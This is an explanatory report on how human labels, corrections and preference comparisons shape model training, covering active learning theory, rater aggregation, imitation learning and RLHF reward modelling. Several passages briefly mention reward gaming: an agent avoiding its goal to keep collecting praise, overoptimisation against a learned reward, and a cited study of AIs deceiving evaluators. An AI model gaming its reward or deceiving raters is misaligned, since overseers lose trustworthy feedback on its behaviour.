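# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how human feedback during training shapes what a system learns to do

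## How people take part in training a model

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people's judgements change what a system learns while engineers are still building it. People might label photographs, correct a robot's mistakes, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or decide what the system should predict. A rater is someone a company asks or pays to label examples or judge outputs, while a user is someone who gives feedback while using a product.

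### What training does

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples, each an input $x_i$ paired with the output $y_i$ that they want. A loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between the model's output and the wanted one into a number, and training looks for parameters that make the average gap small:

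$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

At each step of the search, the computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves the parameter slightly that way. All inputs share the same parameters, so a step taken for one example also shifts the model's output on inputs that nobody has looked at. This is how a few thousand human judgements can shape the answers to millions of questions, and how a mistake in those judgements spreads. Engineers therefore test a model on examples kept out of training.

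Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of the correct output. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and looks by trial and error for behaviour that collects more reward over time. The agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps a situation or prompt to an action or answer. In this report, the policy is usually a neural network. Someone has to supply the rewards but doesn't need to know the right action in advance, and training will push the policy towards whatever earns reward.

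### Where people step in

Suppose a company is building a home-care assistant that answers medication questions from people living at home and the carers who visit them. One evening a man writes that he forgot his morning blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two tomorrow.

The simplest thing a person can contribute is a label, the answer that training teaches the model to reproduce. A pharmacist on the project sees the man's question but nothing from the assistant. She writes the reply she would want, telling him to skip the missed tablet, take one tomorrow as usual and not double up. (She might instead tick a box, such as "routine" or "refer to a doctor".) The company stores the question with her reply, which becomes a $y_i$ in the formula above. Labels change only the targets of training. Under active learning, the algorithm also picks which questions she answers, often those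 the model is least certain about.

A correction is a person's replacement for, or veto of, something the system did, fed back into training. For example, a reviewer reading an assistant's drafts might find one that wrongly advises two tablets, and rewrite or block it. The stored record holds the situation, the draft and the replacement, if there is one. People make corrections where the assistant went wrong, so corrections change the mix of training examples as well as the targets.

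Her edit changes the model only if it is fed back into training. If it only repairs the message to this one patient, the model's parameters stay the same and the same error can return the next day. Sporring (2026) draws the same distinction in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* for image segmentation, the task of outlining objects in pictures. Some tools use a click to improve the outline on the screen, while others use it to train a model for later images. One system in his review, BIFSeg, updates its parameters only to fit the image at hand, so a change in parameters does not prove lasting learning.

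Giving preferences is less work for the person. A rater sees two drafts for the same question and chooses the better one, and the company stores the choice. These choices change the score used in reinforcement learning, usually through a reward model that learns to predict them and then scores outputs in the raters' place. The survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the system can end up performing better than the people who taught it, because training treats neither option as ideal. The survey also illustrates a drawback with a warehouse robot that offers two equally bad ways to grip a box, leaving the person no way to show it a good one. Similarly, a rater who sees two drafts with the same wrong answer still has to choose one of them.

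Before any of this, someone at the company decided that the assistant would receive the patient's medication list but not his kidney results. They also decided that it should imitate pharmacists rather than maximize satisfaction ratings, that it must never name a dose above the licensed maximum, and that missing an emergency counts as far worse than making an unnecessary referral. These decisions fix the model form, which consists of the target predicted, the inputs, the class of model and the constraints on it. The people who make them look at specifications and summaries of errors, then record their decisions as settings or lines of code. Because these decisions change $f$, $x$ and $\ell$ themselves, they govern what effect every later label can have. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) list several ways expert advice has entered models at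 this level, including the selection of input features, a starting structure that data then refine, and logical rules that act as constraints.

Novices can do some of this too. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, a 2010 tool that showed people a table of a classifier's right and wrong predictions and let them raise or lower each kind of error directly. The software then recomputed the classifier's decision boundaries to match. They also report a 2007 study in which researchers gave people paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them respond however they liked. The participants produced about 500 pieces of feedback, which went beyond labels to include proposals for new features and changes to the weight of existing ones.

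### Who controls the process

Surveys of the field more often divide it by who controls the training process. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey et al., 2024) sets out the usual scheme. In active learning, the system controls the process and the person supplies labels on request. In machine teaching, a domain expert controls it, deciding what data the model gets and in what order, without needing skill in machine learning. In interactive machine learning, which lies between the two, the person and the system respond to each other frequently.

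Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference method just described, fits only loosely under interactive machine learning, where Vázquez-Lema and colleagues place it. Amershi and colleagues define interactive machine learning by rapid, focused and incremental updates, which let people see the effect of one input before they give the next. Knox, in the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, also requires that the person observe the result of learning. But raters who compare chatbot answers commonly work through large batches between updates, and may never see the model that their choices produced. It seems more useful to work out which participant selects each part of the supervision, as Sporring suggests, than to put a whole application under one name. For the home-care assistant, engineers pick the questions, the model generates the drafts, and the rater controls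 a single bit of information per pair.

Another common division is by stage of work. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) separates data, model training and application. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues similarly distinguish roles before, during and after learning. People design input features or arrange examples from easy to hard before learning begins, and experts may judge the model's explanations of its predictions afterwards.

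### From Crayons to chatbots

Researchers have wanted to build programs that take advice since at least John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term "interactive machine learning" into the study of human-computer interaction with *Interactive machine learning* (2003), which presented a tool named Crayons. It let interface designers build classifiers for camera images, for example to separate skin from background. A designer painted a few strokes on a picture, the software trained a classifier and showed how it labeled every pixel, and the designer painted again wherever the labels were wrong.

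Fails and Olsen thought classical machine learning assumed a few well-chosen features, scarce data and days available for training, but Crayons had more than 150 features per pixel and a person waiting for the result. Sporring reports timings from their study of ten users. People took between three and four minutes on average to reach 97.5% agreement with a reference using the algorithm that generalised better, and about ten and a half minutes using an alternative that fitted each update faster. The study was small and reported no statistical tests, but the wide gap suggests that the speed of one update is a poor predictor of the speed of the whole loop.

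A decade later, Amershi and colleagues gathered studies of this kind and focused on the people in them, who were less predictable than the algorithms allowed for. Training the models also changed the people. Music students who trained gesture-controlled instruments learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to match what the model could learn. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

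Preference training then extended human feedback to much larger systems. Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in 2017, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues applied human feedback to language models that follow instructions. Paid workers still help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to the company's 2026 system card, or safety and capability report, for Claude Opus 4.8. The passage is reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy clauses.

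The designer with the paintbrush was going to use the classifier herself and could see where it failed. In later work, paid raters judge answers for strangers, so someone other than the rater finds out whether the answers were any good.

### Training feedback and approval of decisions

In law and in company statements, "human in the loop" also means a person who reviews a finished system's decisions before they take effect. If the home-care company released its assistant and hired a nurse to approve each answer, she could stop a bad answer from reaching a patient, but the assistant would not change unless the company also collected her rejections and trained it on them. The rater's choice during training may alter thousands of future answers, but she cannot stop any particular one from reaching a patient.

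Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that talk of loops blurs the difference between human involvement in training and in inference, the stage at which a trained model produces outputs. They argue that this makes finished systems seem safe without justification. They accept that interactive learning is a loop, since feedback returns to the model and changes it, but write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". To assess any claim about a human in the loop, they ask whether the person acts during training or inference.

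The paper's test is a good one, but its claim that systems which learn from interactive feedback are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings is too broad. The claim may be fair for systems that keep learning from an operator's corrections while in use. It would be wrong for systems trained with human feedback before release, which include today's chatbots.

Natarajan and colleagues make a related distinction, based on who makes the decision. A video recommender that takes users' corrections still chooses what to show, whereas a doctor who receives a warning about a prescription still decides what to prescribe. They would reserve the name "human-in-the-loop" for the recommender and call the doctor's case "AI-in-the-loop". Accuracy is a reasonable measure for the recommender, but the doctor's case has to be evaluated by what happens to patients, which can't be determined from the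 model's accuracy.

### The assumption that people supply the truth

Training methods commonly treat what a person enters as the truth, give or take some random error. Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski, in a paper that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) include in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, describe this as treating people as oracles, and name RLHF as the most notable case. If $f(q)$ is the true answer to a query $q$, a typical model of the person's reply $h$ is

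$$h = f(q) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise, centred on zero and independent from one reply to the next. Under that model more feedback is the cure for bad feedback, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ten pharmacists who each slip now and then will outvote their slips. Ten raters who all favour the more soothing answer will not, and an eleventh only makes the error look better established.

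Katt and Kaski give three reasons to doubt the model. People may not know the answer, they have biases, and they sometimes deliberately distort their replies to steer the system. In their simulations, artificial users who distorted their scores with an accurate understanding of the learner helped it more than truthful scores did, while those with a mistaken understanding made it worse. No real people took part, so the simulations show what strategic feedback could do but not how common it is.

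Older studies did involve real people. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that constantly asked questions annoyed its teachers, some of whom reported that they stopped paying attention. In other studies, people who trained agents by reward gave far more praise than blame. An agent that maximizes its total reward over the long run can then do better by avoiding its goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise.

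Expert feedback is not always enough to make a model work well. A pathologist who worked with Vázquez-Lema and colleagues corrected 19 segmented images of breast tissue, and the segmentation improved. He also indicated which areas a second model should use to infer a tumour's genetic subtype, but that model's results stayed poor. The researchers concluded that some problems are hard even for the expert.

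### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem about human feedback shows what must follow if its assumptions hold, such as how many labels are enough when every label is correct. It can also reveal a flaw that no amount of data would fix. Finding out whether real pharmacists or raters satisfy the assumptions requires observing them.

Controlled experiments change one part of the process, such as the type of feedback, and keep the rest fixed. They can show cause and effect for the people, tasks and models involved. Many use simulated people, which is cheaper and easier to repeat, but Sporring is wary of what readers conclude from these experiments. A program that computes clicks from a finished reference outline already has the right answer, whereas a person may overlook an error or not bother to fix it. He also warns against using the number of clicks to measure effort, because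 a few difficult clicks can take longer than many easy ones.

Surveys and audits of raters show who gives the feedback, how often raters disagree, and what conditions they work under. These studies can reveal a slant in the data, but to show that a model learns that slant, researchers have to train one on the data and test it.

Records from deployed systems, such as incident reports and companies' accounts of updates they withdrew, document failures that affected real users, at a scale no laboratory matches. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can also happen outside experiments. Its cause is harder to establish, because companies tend to change several things in one release and choose what to publish afterwards.

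## Theory of labels and corrections

The earliest theorems about labelling assume that the labeller is never wrong. Under that assumption, an algorithm that chooses which examples to have labelled can sometimes learn from ten labels what would otherwise take a thousand. Later theorems show how much of this reduction remains when labellers make mistakes.

### How an algorithm picks its questions

Most active learning methods follow a loop that Dasgupta describes in *Two faces of active learning*. Engineers start with a pool of unlabelled examples and ask a person to label a few at random. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

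1. Fit a model to the labels collected so far.
2. Score every unlabelled example by how informative its label is likely to be.
3. Send the example with the highest score to the person, who labels it.
4. Add the new label to the training set and fit the model again.

A common score is the model's uncertainty. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, one version is

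$$u(x) = 1 - \max_y\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

With two possible answers, $u$ is highest where the model assigns them equal probability. Another approach is to train a committee of models on the same labels and query the examples on which they disagree most. Disagreement means that the labels so far are consistent with more than one answer, which may not show in the predictions of a single overconfident model.

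To see what the loop can save, suppose the home-care assistant has to learn how late a tablet can be before the patient should skip it. The pharmacist answers "take it" if the tablet is less than $w$ hours late and "skip it" otherwise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of future questions that the assistant is allowed to get wrong using the cutoff it learns.

In passive learning, she labels questions drawn at random. After $m$ labels, the engineers know only that $w$ lies between the latest "take it" and the earliest "skip it". Roughly $1/m$ of all questions fall in that gap, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, or about 1,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

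An active learner can collect the same 1,000 questions unlabelled, sort them by hours late and ask the pharmacist about the middle one. If she answers "skip it", the cutoff lies in the earlier half, and the algorithm can label the later half "skip it" without asking. Each answer halves what remains, so the search takes about $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ labels. For an error rate of one in a million, Dasgupta gives 20 labels for active learning and a million for passive learning. The engineers still need a large pool of questions, but the pharmacist labels very few of them. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that any passive method can benefit from binary search here, reaching the accuracy of $m$ labels with only $\log_2(m) + 1$ requests.

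The result assumes that the pharmacist is always right and that a single cutoff explains all her answers.

### Where the saving disappears

The reduction in labels can disappear even with a perfect labeller. Suppose that patients in one narrow age band need a referral to a doctor and everyone else gets a routine answer. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, divides a line, here the range of ages, into $1/\varepsilon$ slices, each holding a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, and the band can be any one of them. A "routine" answer rules out only the slice it came from. To have an even chance of finding the band, any learner must query about half the slices, or about 500 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. This is a problem for safety because rare exceptions are often what engineers most want labels to reveal.

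A wide band is much easier to learn, because the difficulty is in finding the first referral. If the band covers a tenth of the questions, about ten labels on randomly chosen questions should turn up one referral, and two binary searches of about ten labels each will then find the edges.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies a way around this that requires more from the person. The algorithm presents a set of candidate rules, and she supplies an example that all of them get wrong, if one exists. One known referral is enough to bring the number of labels back down to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An experienced pharmacist may well remember such a case, but the theorem assumes that she will produce one whenever one exists.

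An early mistaken label can make binary search rule out the true cutoff for good, because the search discards half the remaining candidates after each answer and never returns to them. If the pharmacist errs independently on 5% of questions, the chance that ten answers in a row are correct is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) notes that binary search works badly with even a little noise. The search also quickly narrows to questions near the cutoff, where a careful person is most likely to hesitate, so it tends to collect the least reliable labels in the pool.

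A better algorithm can tolerate some mistakes, but there is a limit to what it can save. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best rule that the model could possibly learn. It is above zero if raters make mistakes or if no available rule fits their answers. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the error that engineers will accept on top of $\nu$, and let $d$ measure how flexible the class of rules is ($d = 1$ for a single cutoff). In the survey *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives these lower bounds on the number of labels in the worst case, ignoring constants:

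$$\text{passive: } \frac{d\,\nu}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{active: } \frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With $d = 1$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, passive learning needs on the order of 100,000 labels and active learning 10,000. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both numbers, so the saving stays tenfold. With a perfect labeller, active learning needed only ten labels.

For two decades nobody knew whether every class of rules could get even this much, because the general guarantees contained an extra factor that depended on the problem and could cancel the gain. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that factor from the leading term, so every class benefits when no rule fits perfectly. This is compatible with the narrow-band example because noise pushes the number of labels passive learning needs far above $1/\varepsilon$,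 which leaves room for active learning to use fewer even on hard problems.

Some kinds of noise are also much less harmful than others. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds that active learning keeps a nearly exponential advantage for cutoffs under bounded noise, where the correct answer to every question is clearly more likely than the wrong one, but gains little for narrow bands. The algorithm can ask many similar questions at each step and go with the majority answer. This works only if the mistakes are independent, so it can't correct for a pharmacist who misremembers the cutoff and gives the same wrong answer every time.

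### The bias that querying creates

Letting an algorithm choose which examples people label can also mislead the model, even when every label is correct. The algorithm is designed to pick unusual examples, so the training set looks less and less like the cases the system will face.

Dasgupta illustrates this with four groups of examples along a line, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The correct answer is always "no" in the first group and always "yes" in the second. In the third group it changes from "no" to "yes" halfway along, and in the fourth it is always "yes". The model must use a single cutoff, with "no" to the left and "yes" to the right.

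A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups. The first cutoff then falls in the third group, where the model is least certain, and so does every later query. The learner ends up with a cutoff in the middle of that group and mislabels the whole second group, for an error of 5%. A cutoff just left of the second group would have an error of only 2.5%. Further labels will never fix this, because the model assigns wrong labels to the second group with high confidence and so never queries it.

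One remedy is to track every rule the labels still allow and query any example on which two of those rules disagree. Cutoffs on both sides of the second group then remain possible until someone labels it. Dasgupta also describes a later version that works even when no rule fits all the labels.

Another remedy is to choose queries by lottery and correct for the odds. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, weight each labelled example by the inverse of the chance that the algorithm would query it. If $p_i$ is that chance and $q_i$ is 1 when the person labels example $i$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises

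$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q_i}{p_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

An example with a one-in-ten chance of being queried counts ten times if it is queried. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss over the fully labelled pool. Every query probability $p_i$ has to be above zero, and very small values make the estimate unstable because a few examples then account for most of the total weight.

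Engineers also need to check whether the finished model is accurate, which can take more labels than training it did. *Active Learning* credits this distinction between training and checking to Balcan and colleagues. In the age-band example, a model that predicts "routine" for everyone might be perfect before any labels are collected, but showing that no band exists would still take about $1/\varepsilon$ labels.

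### Combining several raters

A company that doubts its raters can ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If each rater is right 80% of the time and the raters err independently, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 98.8%. But if the raters always err on the same questions, for example because they all learned from the same outdated leaflet, the majority is right 80% of the time however many raters vote.

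Voting removes only independent errors, and it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose that on some questions each rater chooses a soothing but wrong answer 60% of the time. One rater is then right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three about 35% and a majority vote of eleven about 25%.

Majority voting also counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed an alternative for recovering patients' true responses from recorded answers that didn't always agree. Their model gives each rater $m$ a confusion matrix, whose entry $C^{(m)}_{k,a}$ is the probability that the rater answers $a$ when the true answer is $k$. It also includes the frequency $\pi_k$ of each true answer.

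If engineers knew the true answers, they could work out the error rates by counting. Conversely, if they knew the error rates, they could work out the probable answers. They know neither, so the algorithm starts with a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) writes out a recent version. In the first calculation, the probability that item $i$ has true answer $k$ is

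$$\gamma_i(k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\,a_i^{(m)}}$$

where $a_i^{(m)}$ is rater $m$'s answer to item $i$. In the second, the algorithm treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the frequencies and error rates. For $N$ items,

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i(k), \qquad C^{(m)}_{k,a} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_i(k)\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{(m)} = a\big]}{\sum_i \gamma_i(k)}$$

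It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A reliable rater can then outvote two weak ones. Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time answers "refer", two raters who are each right 60% of the time answer "routine", and both answers are equally common overall. The first rater's answer gives odds of $0.95/0.05 = 19$ for "refer", and the other two together give odds of $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$ for "routine", so the probability that "refer" is correct is about 89%.

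The method assumes that each item has one true answer and that the raters' replies are independent given that answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality, but one that has proved very useful. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that the method's error rate becomes exponentially small when its model is right. They also warn that the method can lose accuracy when the model is wrong, and that majority voting is more robust.

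The model is clearly wrong when raters share a bias. Raters who make the same mistake agree with one another, and because the algorithm estimates reliability only from agreement, it rates them highly and marks down a colleague who disagrees, even when she is right. Only information from outside the group, such as a set of independently checked answers, can expose the problem. The GitHub study used 400 human labels to set the algorithm's starting values. Its two "raters" were language models, whose independence seems doubtful because such models often learn from similar text.

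### Why copying demonstrations can fail

So far, each label has concerned a separate question, and a wrong answer to one has no effect on the next. When a system acts many times in a row, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose the home-care company trains its assistant on complete conversations between pharmacists and patients, and the pharmacists always begin by asking which medicine the patient takes. If the assistant once fails to ask, it is soon in a conversation unlike any it was trained on. It then has little guidance about what to do next and is more likely to make another mistake.

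Researchers call this kind of copying behaviour cloning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance per step that the copy acts differently from the demonstrator, measured in situations that the demonstrator reached. Let $T$ be the number of steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a policy. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the copy $\hat{\pi}$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ satisfy

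$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the theorem allows an extra cost of up to 100, which is the most any policy could incur over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

Real losses can be much smaller than the bound, but they can also be serious. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

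$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, this comes to about 29. If each mistake affected only its own step, the model would make one mistake on average.

The theorem compares the copy with the demonstrator, not with ideal behaviour. If the pharmacists give bad advice, a perfect copy will give it too.

### Corrections where the learner goes wrong

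Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect labels in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the person's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every situation that it reaches.
3. Ask the person what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and retrain on everything.
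5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In early rounds the person can also take control part of the time, because a poorly trained policy ends up in situations that a better one would never reach.

In the home-care example, the assistant would talk to test patients, and a pharmacist would write the reply she would have given at each turn of every conversation. If the assistant forgot to ask about the medicine, her reply for the next turn would show it how to recover. The original demonstrations had no such example because the pharmacists never forgot to ask.

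After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error that the best available policy would make across all the situations gathered over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, $\varepsilon_N = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 1 plus the constant, compared with 100 for plain copying. Using the same error for both favours DAgger, because the situations the learner reaches may be harder to fit than the demonstrator's, which would make $\varepsilon_N$ larger than $\varepsilon$.

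The improvement also depends on whether the pharmacist can recover from the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant forgets a question, she can ask it a turn later, so $u$ is small. If a patient has already taken a double dose on the assistant's instructions, she may be unable to undo the damage. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

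The proof for DAgger assumes that a person is available in every round and can correctly say what she would do in a situation she had no part in creating. DAgger can also require many labels. With a fixed number of runs per round, the basic guarantee needs on the order of $T^2$ rounds. For $T = 100$, that means 10,000 rounds and, at 100 labels per run, about a million labels before constants. Ross and colleagues note that a finer analysis might reduce the number of rounds to the order of $T$, which would still mean about 10,000 labels. These are worst-case figures, and only experiments can show how many labels people have to give in practice.

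### When plain copying is enough

For more than a decade, many researchers took the gap between $T^2$ and $T$ as evidence that copying needs live correction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of the gap came from the analysis. They study copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the demonstrator's action. Language models already train this way. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the copy's shortfall in reward is at most

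$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward that one run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $T$ does not appear directly. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with DAgger. If the only reward is a single point for success at the end, the length makes no difference.

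This is consistent with the older theorem, which starts from an average error per step. An average of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean one slip in every run, or 100 slips in one run out of every hundred. In the first case, every run may go off course, with a penalty of up to 100 each time. In the second, 99 runs out of 100 are perfect, and the average penalty is at most 1. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs that contain any slip. Until the first slip, the copy and the demonstrator are in the same situations, so this share is the same whichever of them is acting. A copy that rarely slips anywhere in a demonstration will therefore rarely end up in unfamiliar situations when it acts on its own.

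They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method of live correction can do better in every case. DAgger can still help when a policy has separate parameters for each time step, but nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps.

The result requires a consistent demonstrator and a model that can represent her rule. Two pharmacists who answer the same message differently break the first condition. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even with live correction.

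The home-care assistant would break the second condition, because the pharmacists can see kidney results that it never receives. No setting of its parameters could reproduce replies that depend on those results. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study models that cannot represent what they copy, including language models that learn to predict each next fragment of text. They compare the learned model's error with that of the best model in its class. They find that, for any training objective based on predicting the next fragment, the ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to the length of the text in the worst case. Other methods can in principle avoid this growth.

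A chatbot chooses from a fixed list of text fragments and can match the demonstrator exactly, but a robot arm that turns through a continuous range of angles will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away on their own. The proof covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, simple policy. Foster and colleagues found that the number of steps made no difference on a simulated walking robot, but the theorem describes the worst case, so some tasks can be easier, and their demonstrator was a trained program.

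Simchowitz and colleagues identify two solutions for stable systems. Engineers can use a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several movements at a time, or they can use plain copying with demonstrations varied enough to cover situations near the demonstrator's usual path. A person who performs the task almost identically every time may therefore be a poor teacher. If the physical system is unstable, ordinary demonstrations alone aren't enough for any method in the worst case, and the learner needs either more varied demonstrations or a chance to act and receive feedback.

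## Theory of learning from preferences

Preferences only require someone who can recognise the better of two answers, whereas labels and corrections require someone who can produce the right one. But preferences carry less information. If the pharmacist rewrites a draft, the algorithm has a text to copy, but if she only picks draft A over draft B, engineers still have to work out how much better A is and what her choice implies for drafts she never saw. They do this with a statistical model of how people choose.

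### From choices to a reward

The usual model is the one Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a number $r$, its reward, and assumes that people choose between two answers in proportion to $e^r$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The formula predicts that people choose A and B equally often when their rewards are equal. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Engineers use the formula in reverse to infer a reward gap of about 1 when raters choose A over B 73% of the time. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices.

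The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree. If every rater prefers A because B has a typo, the estimated gap between their rewards grows without limit, just as it would if B gave medical advice that could kill someone. A trivial but obvious improvement can therefore earn more reward than an important but debatable one. The model also assumes that reward gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. No set of rewards can represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

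Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how engineers usually build the reward model. They take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. For each pair in which a rater chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c) - r_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher.

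Under ideal conditions, this recovers what people want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every outcome, up to a constant, if people see everything that happened and choose as the formula describes. This is enough to identify the best policy. But real raters disagree with one another, may have their own aims and often see only part of what happened.

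### Training against the reward

Once they have a reward model, engineers could simply look for the policy that scores highest. But the model has learned only from answers that raters compared, and its scores for very different answers may be badly wrong. Experiments have measured the overoptimisation that follows when training pushes too far. Training therefore also penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{start}}$. For a given prompt, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

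$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two policies are. It is zero if they are identical and infinite if $\pi$ sometimes gives an answer that the starting model never would. A larger optimisation strength $\beta$ moves $\pi$ further from the starting model. Many papers instead write $\beta$ for the weight on the KL term, which is $1/\beta$ here, so a larger value in those papers means weaker optimisation.

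The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big]$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + \log Z\right)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

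Training reweights the answers the starting model already gives. Suppose it gives drafts A and B equally often, and raters choose A 73% of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours A by 73 to 27, the same split as the raters. At $\beta = 3$, where optimisation is stronger, it favours A by 95 to 5. Strong optimisation turns a moderate preference among raters into near-certainty in the model, even if the raters' judgements are sound.

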